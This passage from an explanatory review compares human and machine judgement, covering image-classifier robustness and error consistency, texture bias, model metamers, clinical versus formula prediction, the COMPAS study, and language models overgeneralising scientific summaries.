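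A missing denominator also makes it hard to judge whether a repair worked. Most of the incidents came after Waymo's update, but that period was also much longer. Less than two months passed between the first known incident on 22 September 2025 and the end of the update, and almost a year passed between the end of the update and the new investigation. The rate of incidents could therefore have fallen even though their number rose. The update did not eliminate the incidents, since they continued after it.

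An audit can provide a failure rate because the auditor chooses the cases, but it seldom identifies a cause on its own. In two studies, a comparison between hospitals revealed the problem, but finding a cause required an experiment. Zech and colleagues isolated the hospital shortcut by setting the rate of pneumonia themselves, and DeGrave and colleagues showed that the markers mattered by moving them from one image to another.

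## People and machines recognising the same images

An audit of an X-ray classifier measures how often it is wrong, but not whether a person would have done better with the same image. Vision researchers have tested this for everyday objects by showing people and networks the same pictures, then counting how many errors each makes and checking whether both get the same pictures wrong.

### What makes a comparison fair

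Image networks typically choose among the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog. Most people shown a German shepherd would just call it a dog. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, therefore grouped some of these categories into 16 everyday ones, such as dog, chair and car. People answered by clicking one of 16 icons, and the researchers added up the network's probabilities for the detailed categories within each everyday one.

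Viewing time also affects how people and machines compare. The networks in that study passed information through their layers once, from input to output, but the brain also sends signals back to earlier stages. To limit this feedback and make the two kinds of processing more alike, the researchers showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and then replaced it with a noise pattern. People might score higher with more time, so a network that outscores them in such a test may not do so when they can look for longer.

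The choice of pictures can also decide the result. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses experiments that cropped or blurred a photograph step by step until most people failed to recognise it. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71 on average. The drop for computer vision algorithms on the same pictures was only 0.14, which seemed to show that people use features the algorithms lack. When other researchers chose pictures by the point where a network failed, the network's drop was larger than people's.

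### Measuring shared mistakes

Two observers who are both right 80% of the time may fail on the same pictures or on different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure the overlap with error consistency, written κ (kappa). If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of pictures equal to

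c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the share on which they actually are both right or both wrong, then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person and a network each misclassify 20 of 100 pictures. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

| Pictures both get wrong | Pictures both get right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
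| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 |

Accuracy is 80% in every row, so it could not distinguish these cases alone. The measure needs pictures of medium difficulty, because nearly perfect observers make too few mistakes to compare, and observers who are guessing make random ones. It also records only whether an answer is right, so a person who calls a blurred cat a dog and a network that calls it an oven count as agreeing.

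A κ near zero suggests that two observers use different strategies, since observers with the same strategy should find the same pictures hard. A high κ is less informative. It does not prove that the observers work in the same way, because different methods can give the same results. Two sorting programs, for example, can use different methods and still produce the same list every time.

### Pictures with noise, blur and other distortions

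Geirhos and colleagues used their 2018 procedure to test twelve kinds of distortion, most of them at several strengths. Five or six people took part in most of the experiments, and participants judged 82,880 pictures in total. The three networks, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, had trained on ordinary photographs.

People and networks did about equally well when the researchers removed or swapped the colours. People had a small advantage when contrast was low, and a larger one with random noise, blur, rotation and several kinds of warping. The networks also used the categories less evenly as the images got worse. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle, while people still used all 16 categories about equally.

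Networks trained on pictures with one kind of distortion consistently beat people on that distortion but did very badly on others. One network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on noise that shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. The network had therefore not learned to cope with noisy pictures in general.

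### Texture and shape

When a network misclassifies a distorted picture, the error shows that it has lost a cue it needs, but not which one. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, therefore set shape against texture. They ran nine experiments with 97 participants and 48,560 trials in total. In the decisive experiment, ten people and four networks classified 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds. The table counts only answers that named either the shape or the texture.

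| Observer | Answers that followed the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 retrained on pictures with misleading textures | 81% |

A cat with an elephant's skin has no correct label, and participants were told this. The result therefore shows a difference in preference between people and networks rather than errors. Relying on texture causes errors when the texture is missing or misleading. The networks recognised plain photographs as well as people did, but were much worse on black silhouettes and worse still on line drawings.

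The last row shows that the preference is not built into the network's design. For the retraining, the researchers gave every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The same architecture then learned to use shape. It also performed better on every distortion tested except blur, although it had trained on none of them.

Texture seems to have been a shortcut that worked on ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of an object, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When the network was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, this fell to 10.0%.

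### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency (κ) on the pictures with conflicting cues. Pairs of people averaged 0.331, but ResNet-50 and a person averaged only 0.068. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the brain's visual system, did no better, at 0.066. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so the two networks made mostly the same mistakes.

A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reported a larger comparison of 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures. The people completed 85,120 trials and saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. The table shows five of the networks.

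| Network | Training pictures | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million, with text | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50 | About 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| AlexNet | About 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

ViT-L was more accurate than people on average, and Noisy Student was far more accurate. Yet Noisy Student's mistakes resembled human ones about as little as those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text, made the most human-like mistakes, but they still resembled people's mistakes much less than people's mistakes resembled each other's.

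The average hides two patterns. On five of the sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures, people still did better, and the more accurate networks made more human-like mistakes. On the other twelve, the best networks had overtaken people, and the more accurate networks did not make more human-like mistakes.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks agree with each other because they learn the same shortcuts from the same training data. To test this, they compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, a different design trained on the same pictures, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures. κ between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 was 0.74 on sketches and 0.68 on line drawings, while κ between the two ResNet-50s was 0.44 and 0.10. It was also lower between the two ResNet-50s on the other three image sets, though only slightly on silhouettes. Changing the training pictures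 therefore affected the pattern of mistakes more than changing the network design did.

### Ordinary objects in unusual positions

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, built a test set of everyday objects in situations people see in real life, such as a chair lying on its side. They asked crowdworkers to photograph household objects at home, with instructions that randomly varied the object's rotation, the camera's viewpoint and the background. The set has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet.

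On those shared kinds of object, leading networks of the time performed 40 to 45% worse than on other tests. The images are real photographs of familiar things, unlike the pasted birds of Waterbirds, so artificial editing can't explain the drop. The drop suggests that ordinary image collections mostly show objects upright and in their usual places, and that networks had come to depend on this. The overall drop combines the effects of rotation, viewpoint and background.

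In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka (2024) reports that people were excellent at recognising objects from odd viewpoints when they had enough time. Most of the networks and vision-language models tested were unreliable, although Gemini 1.5 did very well. As viewing time got shorter, human accuracy fell to the level of the networks, so people seem to need further processing after the first glance. This may be a kind of mental rotation, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

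### Pictures that a network cannot tell apart

All these tests start with a cue that researchers already suspect. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used a method that starts without one in *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. In colour science, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same. A model metamer is a picture or sound that differs from a natural one but produces nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of a network.

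The researchers show the network a photograph of a dog and record its activity at one stage of processing. They then repeatedly adjust an image of random noise until it produces matching activity at that stage. The network labels the resulting image "dog", as it did the photograph. People who see only the resulting image then have to say what it shows.

A small invented network can show what it means when people fail to recognise an image. Suppose a picture has two pixels with brightness a and b, and the network's first stage passes on only their sum. A picture with a = 3 and b = 1 and another with a = 1 and b = 3 both give 4. All later stages receive the same number, so they must give both pictures the same label, however much training they get. A person can see at once that the bright pixel has changed sides and would use that difference, but the first stage has discarded it.

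People and networks must both ignore some differences between images, since a dog remains a dog when it moves across the picture, but they do not always ignore the same ones. Feather and colleagues tested this with metamers, which are different inputs that produce the same response at a given stage of a network. Metamers from the late stages of image and sound networks were often completely unrecognisable to people. Other networks tended to fail on the same metamers as people did. This means that much of what each network ignored was specific to that network and not required by the task. Changes to the networks made their metamers easier for people to recognise but did not remove the discrepancy between networks and people.

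This is a case of wrong discrimination, and no ordinary test set would reveal it, because cameras don't produce such pictures. For the same reason, researchers can't use metamers to estimate how often a network will fail in use.

### Comparisons with newer models

The older distortion tests have become less useful because huge collections of pictures from the web already contain blur, noise and compression faults. A network trained on these collections may already have been trained on the distortions used to test it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore invented six highly artificial distortions. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They tested 58 networks and 19 people. The people had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and made 11,400 judgements in total.

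On three of the distortions, the best network and the best person did about equally well, although people beat every network on the strongest version of one of them. On the other three, the best network was far ahead. This reverses the 2018 result, and the longer viewing time makes the new result harder to dismiss. However, the researchers chose the strengths of the distortions so that either people or one particular network could only guess at the highest strength, and a different choice could have favoured the other side.

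The networks' mistakes had not become more like people's. Error consistency between networks and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older networks. Li and colleagues suggest that the best networks now combine many cues, probably including background pixels, so spoiling one cue no longer stops them from recognising an image.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human answers from 2021. They grouped the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy and left out those that reduced people to guessing. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet) made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers (the family that includes ViT-L). Under severe distortion, vision transformers made the more human-like mistakes. Averaging over all distortion strengths would hide this reversal. Models trained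 on pictures and text together, mostly older ones such as CLIP, were the most consistently human-like, but none came close to the level of agreement between people.

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) report the first signs of a match between people and machines. They tested 45 models, including 23 available only through their makers' services, on 80 silhouettes of objects. Of these, 34 models were more accurate than people, but only four of them also made errors that were as consistent with people's as people's errors are with one another's. Claude Opus 4.6 led this group. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of that level of consistency, though some were as accurate as the four.

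The estimates are rough because they rest on only 80 pictures. The human answers come from the 2018 experiments, in which people saw each silhouette for 300 milliseconds. The silhouettes have been public for years, so some models may have been trained on them. The ranking of the models changed considerably on a different task, which was to choose the odd one out among coloured marks or objects. A model that makes human-like mistakes on silhouettes may therefore not make them on other tasks.

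The best machines now match or exceed people's accuracy on distorted pictures and silhouettes. Most of them still don't match people's pattern of errors, and the evidence for the few exceptions comes from one small test.

### Does a failed test show a missing ability?

*Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) objects to inferring differences in ability directly from differences in test results. It distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it does in a particular test, where other limits also affect the outcome. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a word when tired, for example, has not forgotten the language. A person and a network may likewise give different answers because they take in images differently, have different time limits or respond in different ways. Firestone recommends giving people and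 machines the same limits, or adapting the task to each.

Vision-language models often miscount the legs in pictures of altered animals, but in *SPHINX* (2025), a set of artificial visual puzzles, GPT-5 beat people at counting shapes by 76% to 55.2%. GPT-5 wrote out its count step by step, while the people had to count in their heads. The people might well have done better with pencil and paper.

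Machines can be at a disadvantage too. Athreya and Malladi tested seven small open models that answer in words, and found that they picked the odd image out little or no better than guessing by position. Image networks of the kind these models contain did much better when the researchers read the answer directly from the networks' internal activity. The small models apparently had information about the pictures that their answers did not reflect.

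Firestone's objection also applies to adversarial images, which are pictures altered or generated to make a network give a wrong answer. In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a machine had given such a picture, and people chose the machine's label more often than chance. Some of these pictures look like meaningless patterns to people, which suggests that networks process images very differently from us, but people may have seen the resemblance all along and not reported it because nobody had asked them to guess the machine's label.

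Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us about Human Vision?* They reanalysed those data and ran five new experiments. They found much weaker agreement between people and machines, which depended on the pictures and the design of the experiment, and no agreement for some standard types of adversarial image.

Another reply is to put people and machines under similar limits and see which differences remain. Restricting people's viewing time was an attempt to do this, and in Ollikka's experiment it removed their advantage in accuracy. But even people with very little time made different mistakes from the networks, so time alone doesn't explain the difference. The objection also applies less to metamers, because the match in activity is measured inside the network and doesn't depend on how the network gives its answer. Firestone's point still holds for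 the human side of that test.

Whether a system lacks an ability or is blocked from using it matters less to people who rely on the system. If a driving system's network can tell a pedestrian from a bicycle but its software does not act on this in time, the person on the road is no safer. The difference matters more for fixing the system, because a missing ability calls for different training, while a blocked one may only need a better way of getting the answer out.

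### Mistakes that people make

Ilievski and colleagues describe overgeneralisation as a problem for both people and machines. Visual illusions are a clear human example. In Edward Adelson's picture of a chequerboard, a cylinder seems to cast a shadow across the squares. A square inside the shadow and another outside it are printed in the same grey, but the one in the shadow looks much lighter, even to people who know that they match. The visual system corrects for shadows, which helps people judge real objects but misleads them when the shadow is only ink on flat paper.

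People also miss things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, because they gave up searching too soon.

Some of this is reasonable, because a rare target calls for stronger evidence, as in Bishop's cancer example. But in that example the harm from a miss outweighed the rarity of the disease, and the same applies to airport screeners and radiologists. A classifier with a fixed threshold would miss the same share of tools whether they were rare or common, as long as they looked the same, because it would not give up searching sooner when they were rare.

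## People and machines making the same judgements

The volunteers who searched pictures for tools could see everything they needed, but in other judgements a person may know something that nobody has entered into the machine. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, raised this possibility in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, using an example that psychologists now call the broken-leg case.

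### The broken-leg case

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, retell the example of a sociologist whose formula predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night. The formula gives Professor X a probability of 0.84 of going on Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would now drop the formula's prediction. The formula does not account for the injury, so it overgeneralises by applying the pattern of ordinary Fridays to this one.

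Researchers leave such facts out of their formulas because each is rare and including them all would lead to the curse of dimensionality. But there are many rare facts, and together they may affect a lot of people. If 100 unrelated facts each applied to one person in 500, about 18% of people would have at least one of them.

This seems to be a good argument for letting people overrule formulas. Grove and Meehl reply that people also see broken legs where there are none. Suppose the outcome is yes or no, and a person disagrees with the formula in a share d of cases. In each of those cases exactly one of them is right. If the person is right in a share q of the disagreements, then

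person's accuracy − formula's accuracy = d(2q − 1)

For example, if the formula is right 70% of the time, the person is right 66% of the time, and they disagree in 20% of cases, then q, the share of disagreements in which the person is right, must be 0.4. In any study where people do worse overall than a formula, they are wrong more often than right when they disagree with it.

Grove and Meehl acknowledge that this does not show every kind of override is a bad idea. People also disagree with a formula because they weigh the same facts badly or inconsistently. Suppose a person disagrees with the formula in 200 of 1,000 cases, and 20 of these are real broken legs. If the person is right in 18 of those 20 and in 62 of the other 180, the total is 80 out of 200, or 0.4 again. Forbidding the 20 broken-leg overrides would make this person's record worse. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had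 separated the two kinds of disagreement.

They suggest that people should override a formula only on very clear evidence. The hip cast qualifies because anyone can see it and everyone agrees on what it prevents. A probability of 0.84 means odds of 5.25 to 1 that the professor will go. A new fact makes staying at home more likely only if it is more than 5.25 times as common among people who stay at home as among those who go. A hip cast easily passes this test. If looking tired in the afternoon is twice as common among those who stay in, it lowers the probability only to 0.72, so somebody who predicted a night at home for that reason would usually be wrong.

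### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists distinguish clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the information in their head, from statistical or mechanical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines it. The earliest comparison of the two that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. His rule counted how many of 21 factors were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the rule at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a large share of the cases undecided.

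A later meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, collected 136 comparisons of this kind on health and human behaviour. The predictions ranged from medical diagnoses to success in a job. Grove and Meehl give these counts:

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 64 |
| About equally accurate | 64 |
| Person clearly more accurate | 8 |

"Clearly" means a difference about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full report of the analysis, gives the average advantage of formulas as about 10%. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the method of analysis.

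In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more, and the formula never had more than they did. Extra information therefore did not usually give people an advantage, and neither did training or experience. The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, so they do not identify a field where people reliably do better.

Clinicians objected that a published formula might not fit the patients of their own clinic, where nobody had tested it. Grove and Meehl answered that a formula with a 20% advantage elsewhere could lose half of it and still be ahead, and that clinicians had also trained on other people's patients. They knew of no evidence that moving a formula would remove its advantage, but that is weaker than evidence that the advantage would survive. Their practical advice to keep a tally of hits and misses over a few hundred local cases is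 better supported.

The meta-analysis measures average accuracy, so a formula could overgeneralise in every unusual case, such as the broken leg, and still be more accurate than the clinicians overall. The analysis also excluded comparisons in which only the clinicians could decline to answer, because they might have skipped the hardest cases. This made the comparison fair, but it means the results don't show how well people and formulas would do if they divided the cases between them.

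### Lay people and the COMPAS score

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) compared its predictions with those of people recruited online, who were not required to have legal training. They wrote short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, giving sex, age and criminal history but not race. Each of 400 participants read 50 descriptions and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. A second group of 400 did the same task with the defendant's race included.

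On average, participants were right 62.1% of the time. For the table, the researchers combined the 20 answers about each defendant by majority vote. A false alarm is a wrong prediction about someone who did not reoffend, and a miss is a wrong prediction about someone who did. All figures are percentages.

| | People, race not shown | People, race shown | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.0 | 66.5 | 65.2 |
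| False alarms, Black defendants | 37.1 | 40.0 | 40.4 |
| False alarms, white defendants | 27.2 | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| Misses, Black defendants | 29.2 | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| Misses, white defendants | 40.3 | 42.1 | 47.9 |

People and COMPAS were about equally accurate, and both wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants. Hiding the defendants' race from the people judging them made little difference, presumably because age and criminal record differ between racial groups. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

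False-alarm rates can differ between two groups even when a prediction is equally reliable for both. Suppose that in each group 60% of those flagged reoffend, and that the predictor flags 60% of all who reoffend. In a group of 1,000 where 500 reoffend, it flags 300 of them and 200 others, so the false-alarm rate among the 500 who do not reoffend is 40%. In a group of 1,000 where 400 reoffend, it flags 240 of them and 160 others, so the rate is 27%. The difference is still harmful, because someone who would not have reoffended is more likely to be flagged merely for belonging to the first group. Recorded reoffending also depends on whom the police arrest.

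Later work has narrowed the conclusion that lay people match the program. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people in three other datasets. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether it was right, and judges seldom get feedback so quickly. The gap between people and algorithms was especially large without this feedback. Algorithms also did better than people when both had a longer list of risk factors.

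The data were also flawed. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Matias Barenstein showed that the news organisation ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its dataset, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The error does not obviously favour either the people or the program, because both judged the same defendants, but their accuracy figures may not hold for a correctly drawn sample.

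The participants in this experiment saw only a few facts from the defendant's file, so none of them could have spotted a "broken leg", a rare fact that should override the usual prediction. The study tests how well people combine recorded facts, but not what a judge might learn from meeting the defendant.

### Summaries that claim more than the study did

A reader can check at once whether a summary of a scientific paper claims more than the original, whereas a formula's prediction about a defendant can only be checked later. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten language models. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts (the short summaries that open scientific papers) and 600 summarised full articles.

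The researchers coded a text as "generalised" if its statement of the results did at least one of three things:

- It made a claim about a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call such a claim a generic.
- It reported the result in the present tense, which suggests that it holds beyond the people studied.
- It recommended an action, such as offering a certain treatment.

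A text with none of these was "restricted". One original abstract, for instance, reported that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for them, omitting the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo.

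Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised. The table shows how many of the summaries were generalised for the four recent models given all three instructions.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

The paper's headline figure, that three models overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, comes from subtracting the original 20 from the first three rows. This net figure understates how often models turned restricted abstracts into generalised summaries. With the plain request, LLaMA 3.3 did this to 71 of the 80 restricted abstracts, or 89%. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

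Across the models, the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" raised the odds of a generalised summary by a factor of 1.9, although it lowered them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one. They did not test this explanation, and they tried only one wording of the instruction. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised summary by 76%.

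To compare the models with people, Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 medical articles that NEJM Journal Watch had also summarised. The Journal Watch summaries, written by specialists for other doctors, were not significantly more general than the articles. The models' summaries were significantly more general, with an odds ratio of 4.85 compared with the human ones. The paper and press reports describe this as "nearly five times as likely", which treats odds as probabilities. If 30% of the human summaries were generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries were, a little over twice as many.

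The models behind this average also differed widely. Compared with the human summaries, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when accessed through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. This comparison did not include Claude, which did best on the abstracts. Press officers, who have reasons to make research sound important, might also have written broader summaries than specialists did.

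The models' tendency to overgeneralise has two plausible explanations. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* quotes Chin-Yee as saying that models may learn it from their training texts. Peters adds that the people who rate answers during training may prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. The study provides no direct experimental evidence for either explanation. The researchers' advice to ask for summaries in the past tense is sensible but also untested in the study, since none of their three instructions asked for the past tense.

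Peters and Chin-Yee collected the summaries from the newer models in March 2025, and much newer models have since replaced those. A follow-up study used ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 but had them rate sentences rather than write summaries. The rates of 26 to 73% therefore describe particular models from early 2025, and how the models of late 2026 would do on the same abstracts is an open question.

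### How far readers stretch a general claim

A broad summary misleads only if readers take it broadly. In that follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) presented 18 research conclusions to 192 lay people and 240 experts, most of them psychologists or biomedical researchers, and 50 times to each of the two models. Each conclusion was written as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". The people and models rated how widely it applied and how credible it was on five-point scales. The table shows how the experts' and models' ratings of generics differed from those of lay people.

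| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Scientists who write "statins reduce the risk" may therefore expect readers to assume limits that lay readers don't. The models' ratings were even further from the scientists' than lay people's were. Knowledge of the field seems to matter more than a degree, because experts from other fields did not differ significantly from lay people. However, those groups were smaller than planned, so the test could have missed a difference.

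Psychologists and biomedical researchers lowered their ratings more than lay people did when a claim was in the past tense rather than generic. The models lowered theirs less than lay people did, or not at all. Peters and colleagues say the models adjusted their ratings upwards, but their figures are relative to the change in lay people's ratings, so they don't establish that the models rated past-tense claims higher than generic ones.

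The researchers also asked how best to report a medium-sized result. Among people, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, often on the grounds that it was clearer for non-experts. Like people, DeepSeek mostly preferred "this study suggests".

These ratings have no right answers. A claim about statins may well apply to most people, in which case a high rating would be correct. The study shows that the groups read the same sentence differently, but it does not show that any of them overgeneralised.

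It is also uncertain whether the present tense misleads lay readers. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025), readers rated generic health headlines as slightly more generalisable than headlines with "some", but no more generalisable than headlines in the past tense. If that holds more widely, some of the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee counted as overgeneralised would have given readers the same impression as the original. Dropping a "some" or a dose limit probably does more harm than changing the past tense to the present.

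### People overgeneralise without any help

Models could have learned the habit from scientists. DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic language in scientific communication*, found that 89% of 1,149 psychology articles described results with generics. Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022), in *Generalization Bias in Science*, argue that this is more than a habit of style, because scientists automatically extend findings from a sample to a wider population, often without noticing that the evidence is insufficient. On this view, asking scientists to be careful is not enough, because they don't know they are doing it.

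The argument combines findings from several branches of cognitive science and is not a direct test. Frequent generics are consistent with it, but scientists could also be choosing deliberately to write boldly for editors and readers. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to test whether scientists believe the broader claim even when they have no reason to make it sound impressive.

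Ilievski and colleagues compare stereotyping, an example of human overgeneralisation, with language models' invention of facts. Stereotypes can arise from illusory correlation, in which people see a link that is not in the data. In *Illusory Correlation in Interpersonal Perception* (1976), David Hamilton and Robert Gifford gave volunteers 39 short descriptions of good or bad behaviour by members of two invented groups.

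| | Good behaviour | Bad behaviour | Share that was bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Smaller group | 9 | 4 | 31% |

Group membership did not predict behaviour, yet the volunteers attributed too much of the bad behaviour to the smaller group and rated its members less favourably. Hamilton and Gifford argue that a rare behaviour by a member of the smaller group stands out and is easier to remember. Klaus Fiedler (1991), in *The Tricky Nature of Skewed Frequency Tables*, offers a simpler explanation. Volunteers forget some of what they read, and with only 13 descriptions of the smaller group, they have less evidence that its members mostly behave well. If Fiedler is right, the bias has a similar cause to the face recognition errors that can result from too little training data.

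Expertise does not protect people from this mistake. Clinical psychologists once believed that suspicious patients draw people with unusual eyes. In *Genesis of Popular but Erroneous Psychodiagnostic Observations* (1967), Loren and Jean Chapman paired drawings with symptoms at random and showed them to students, who reported the same links that clinicians claimed to have learned from experience. The students already held the association, because everyday speech links suspicion with watchful eyes. A clinician with such a belief will see exceptions to the usual pattern in many files that contain none.

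People and machines can thus both rely on a cue that fails, but they come to rely on it in different ways. A trained network can rely only on correlations present in its data, whereas the students saw one that was absent from theirs. A person can also drop a rule after a single remark about a hip cast, while a formula with no input for injuries still gives 0.84.

### What happens when radiologists get a second opinion

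If people know things that machines don't, and machines weigh recorded facts more consistently, using both should reduce errors. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Radiologists judged chest X-rays with or without a program's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The program used only the X-ray.

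The clinical history improved the radiologists' judgements, which confirms that the program's input left out useful information. The program's predictions did not improve those judgements on average, even though the program was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Predictions that were close to certain helped, but less certain ones made the judgements worse.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the program's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both judgements were based on the same image. Bishop's condition for combining X-rays with blood tests therefore did not hold. Given these mistakes, the best arrangement the researchers found was to give most cases to either a radiologist or the program, and only rarely to both.

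### Cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart

To divide the cases well, somebody has to know where people add something. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of cases that are indistinguishable to a whole class of algorithms. Let Y be the outcome and f(X) the prediction of an algorithm f from the recorded inputs X. A group S is indistinguishable, up to a small tolerance α, if

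|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α for every algorithm f in the class

Cov is the covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. So within such a group, no algorithm in the class makes predictions that rise and fall with the outcome. If a person's predictions do, that person must be using something these algorithms miss.

An invented example shows how to use this. Every algorithm in the class gives 100 patients a 50% chance of disease, and 50 of them turn out to have it. A doctor calls 50 of the patients ill and is right about 35. Among the 50 called healthy, 15 are ill. The hospital can then predict 70% for similar patients whom the doctor calls ill and 30% for the rest. The average squared error falls from 0.25 to

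0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

If the doctor had been right about only 25 of the 50 patients called ill, both new estimates would be 50% and the doctor's opinion would make no difference. The doctor's opinion therefore changes the estimates only when it adds real knowledge, so exceptions the doctor only imagines have no effect. In an X-ray task, algorithms often did better on average, but Alur and colleagues found that human judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and they could identify these patients in advance.

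The method needs a record of past cases in which both the person's judgement and the outcome are known. It estimates how reliable a doctor is across a group, so it gives a single decisive fact, such as a hip cast, only the weight of the doctor's average opinion. Such a fact would still require an exception. Like the algorithm, the record can go out of date when the population changes.

### When referral helps and when deference cancels the benefit

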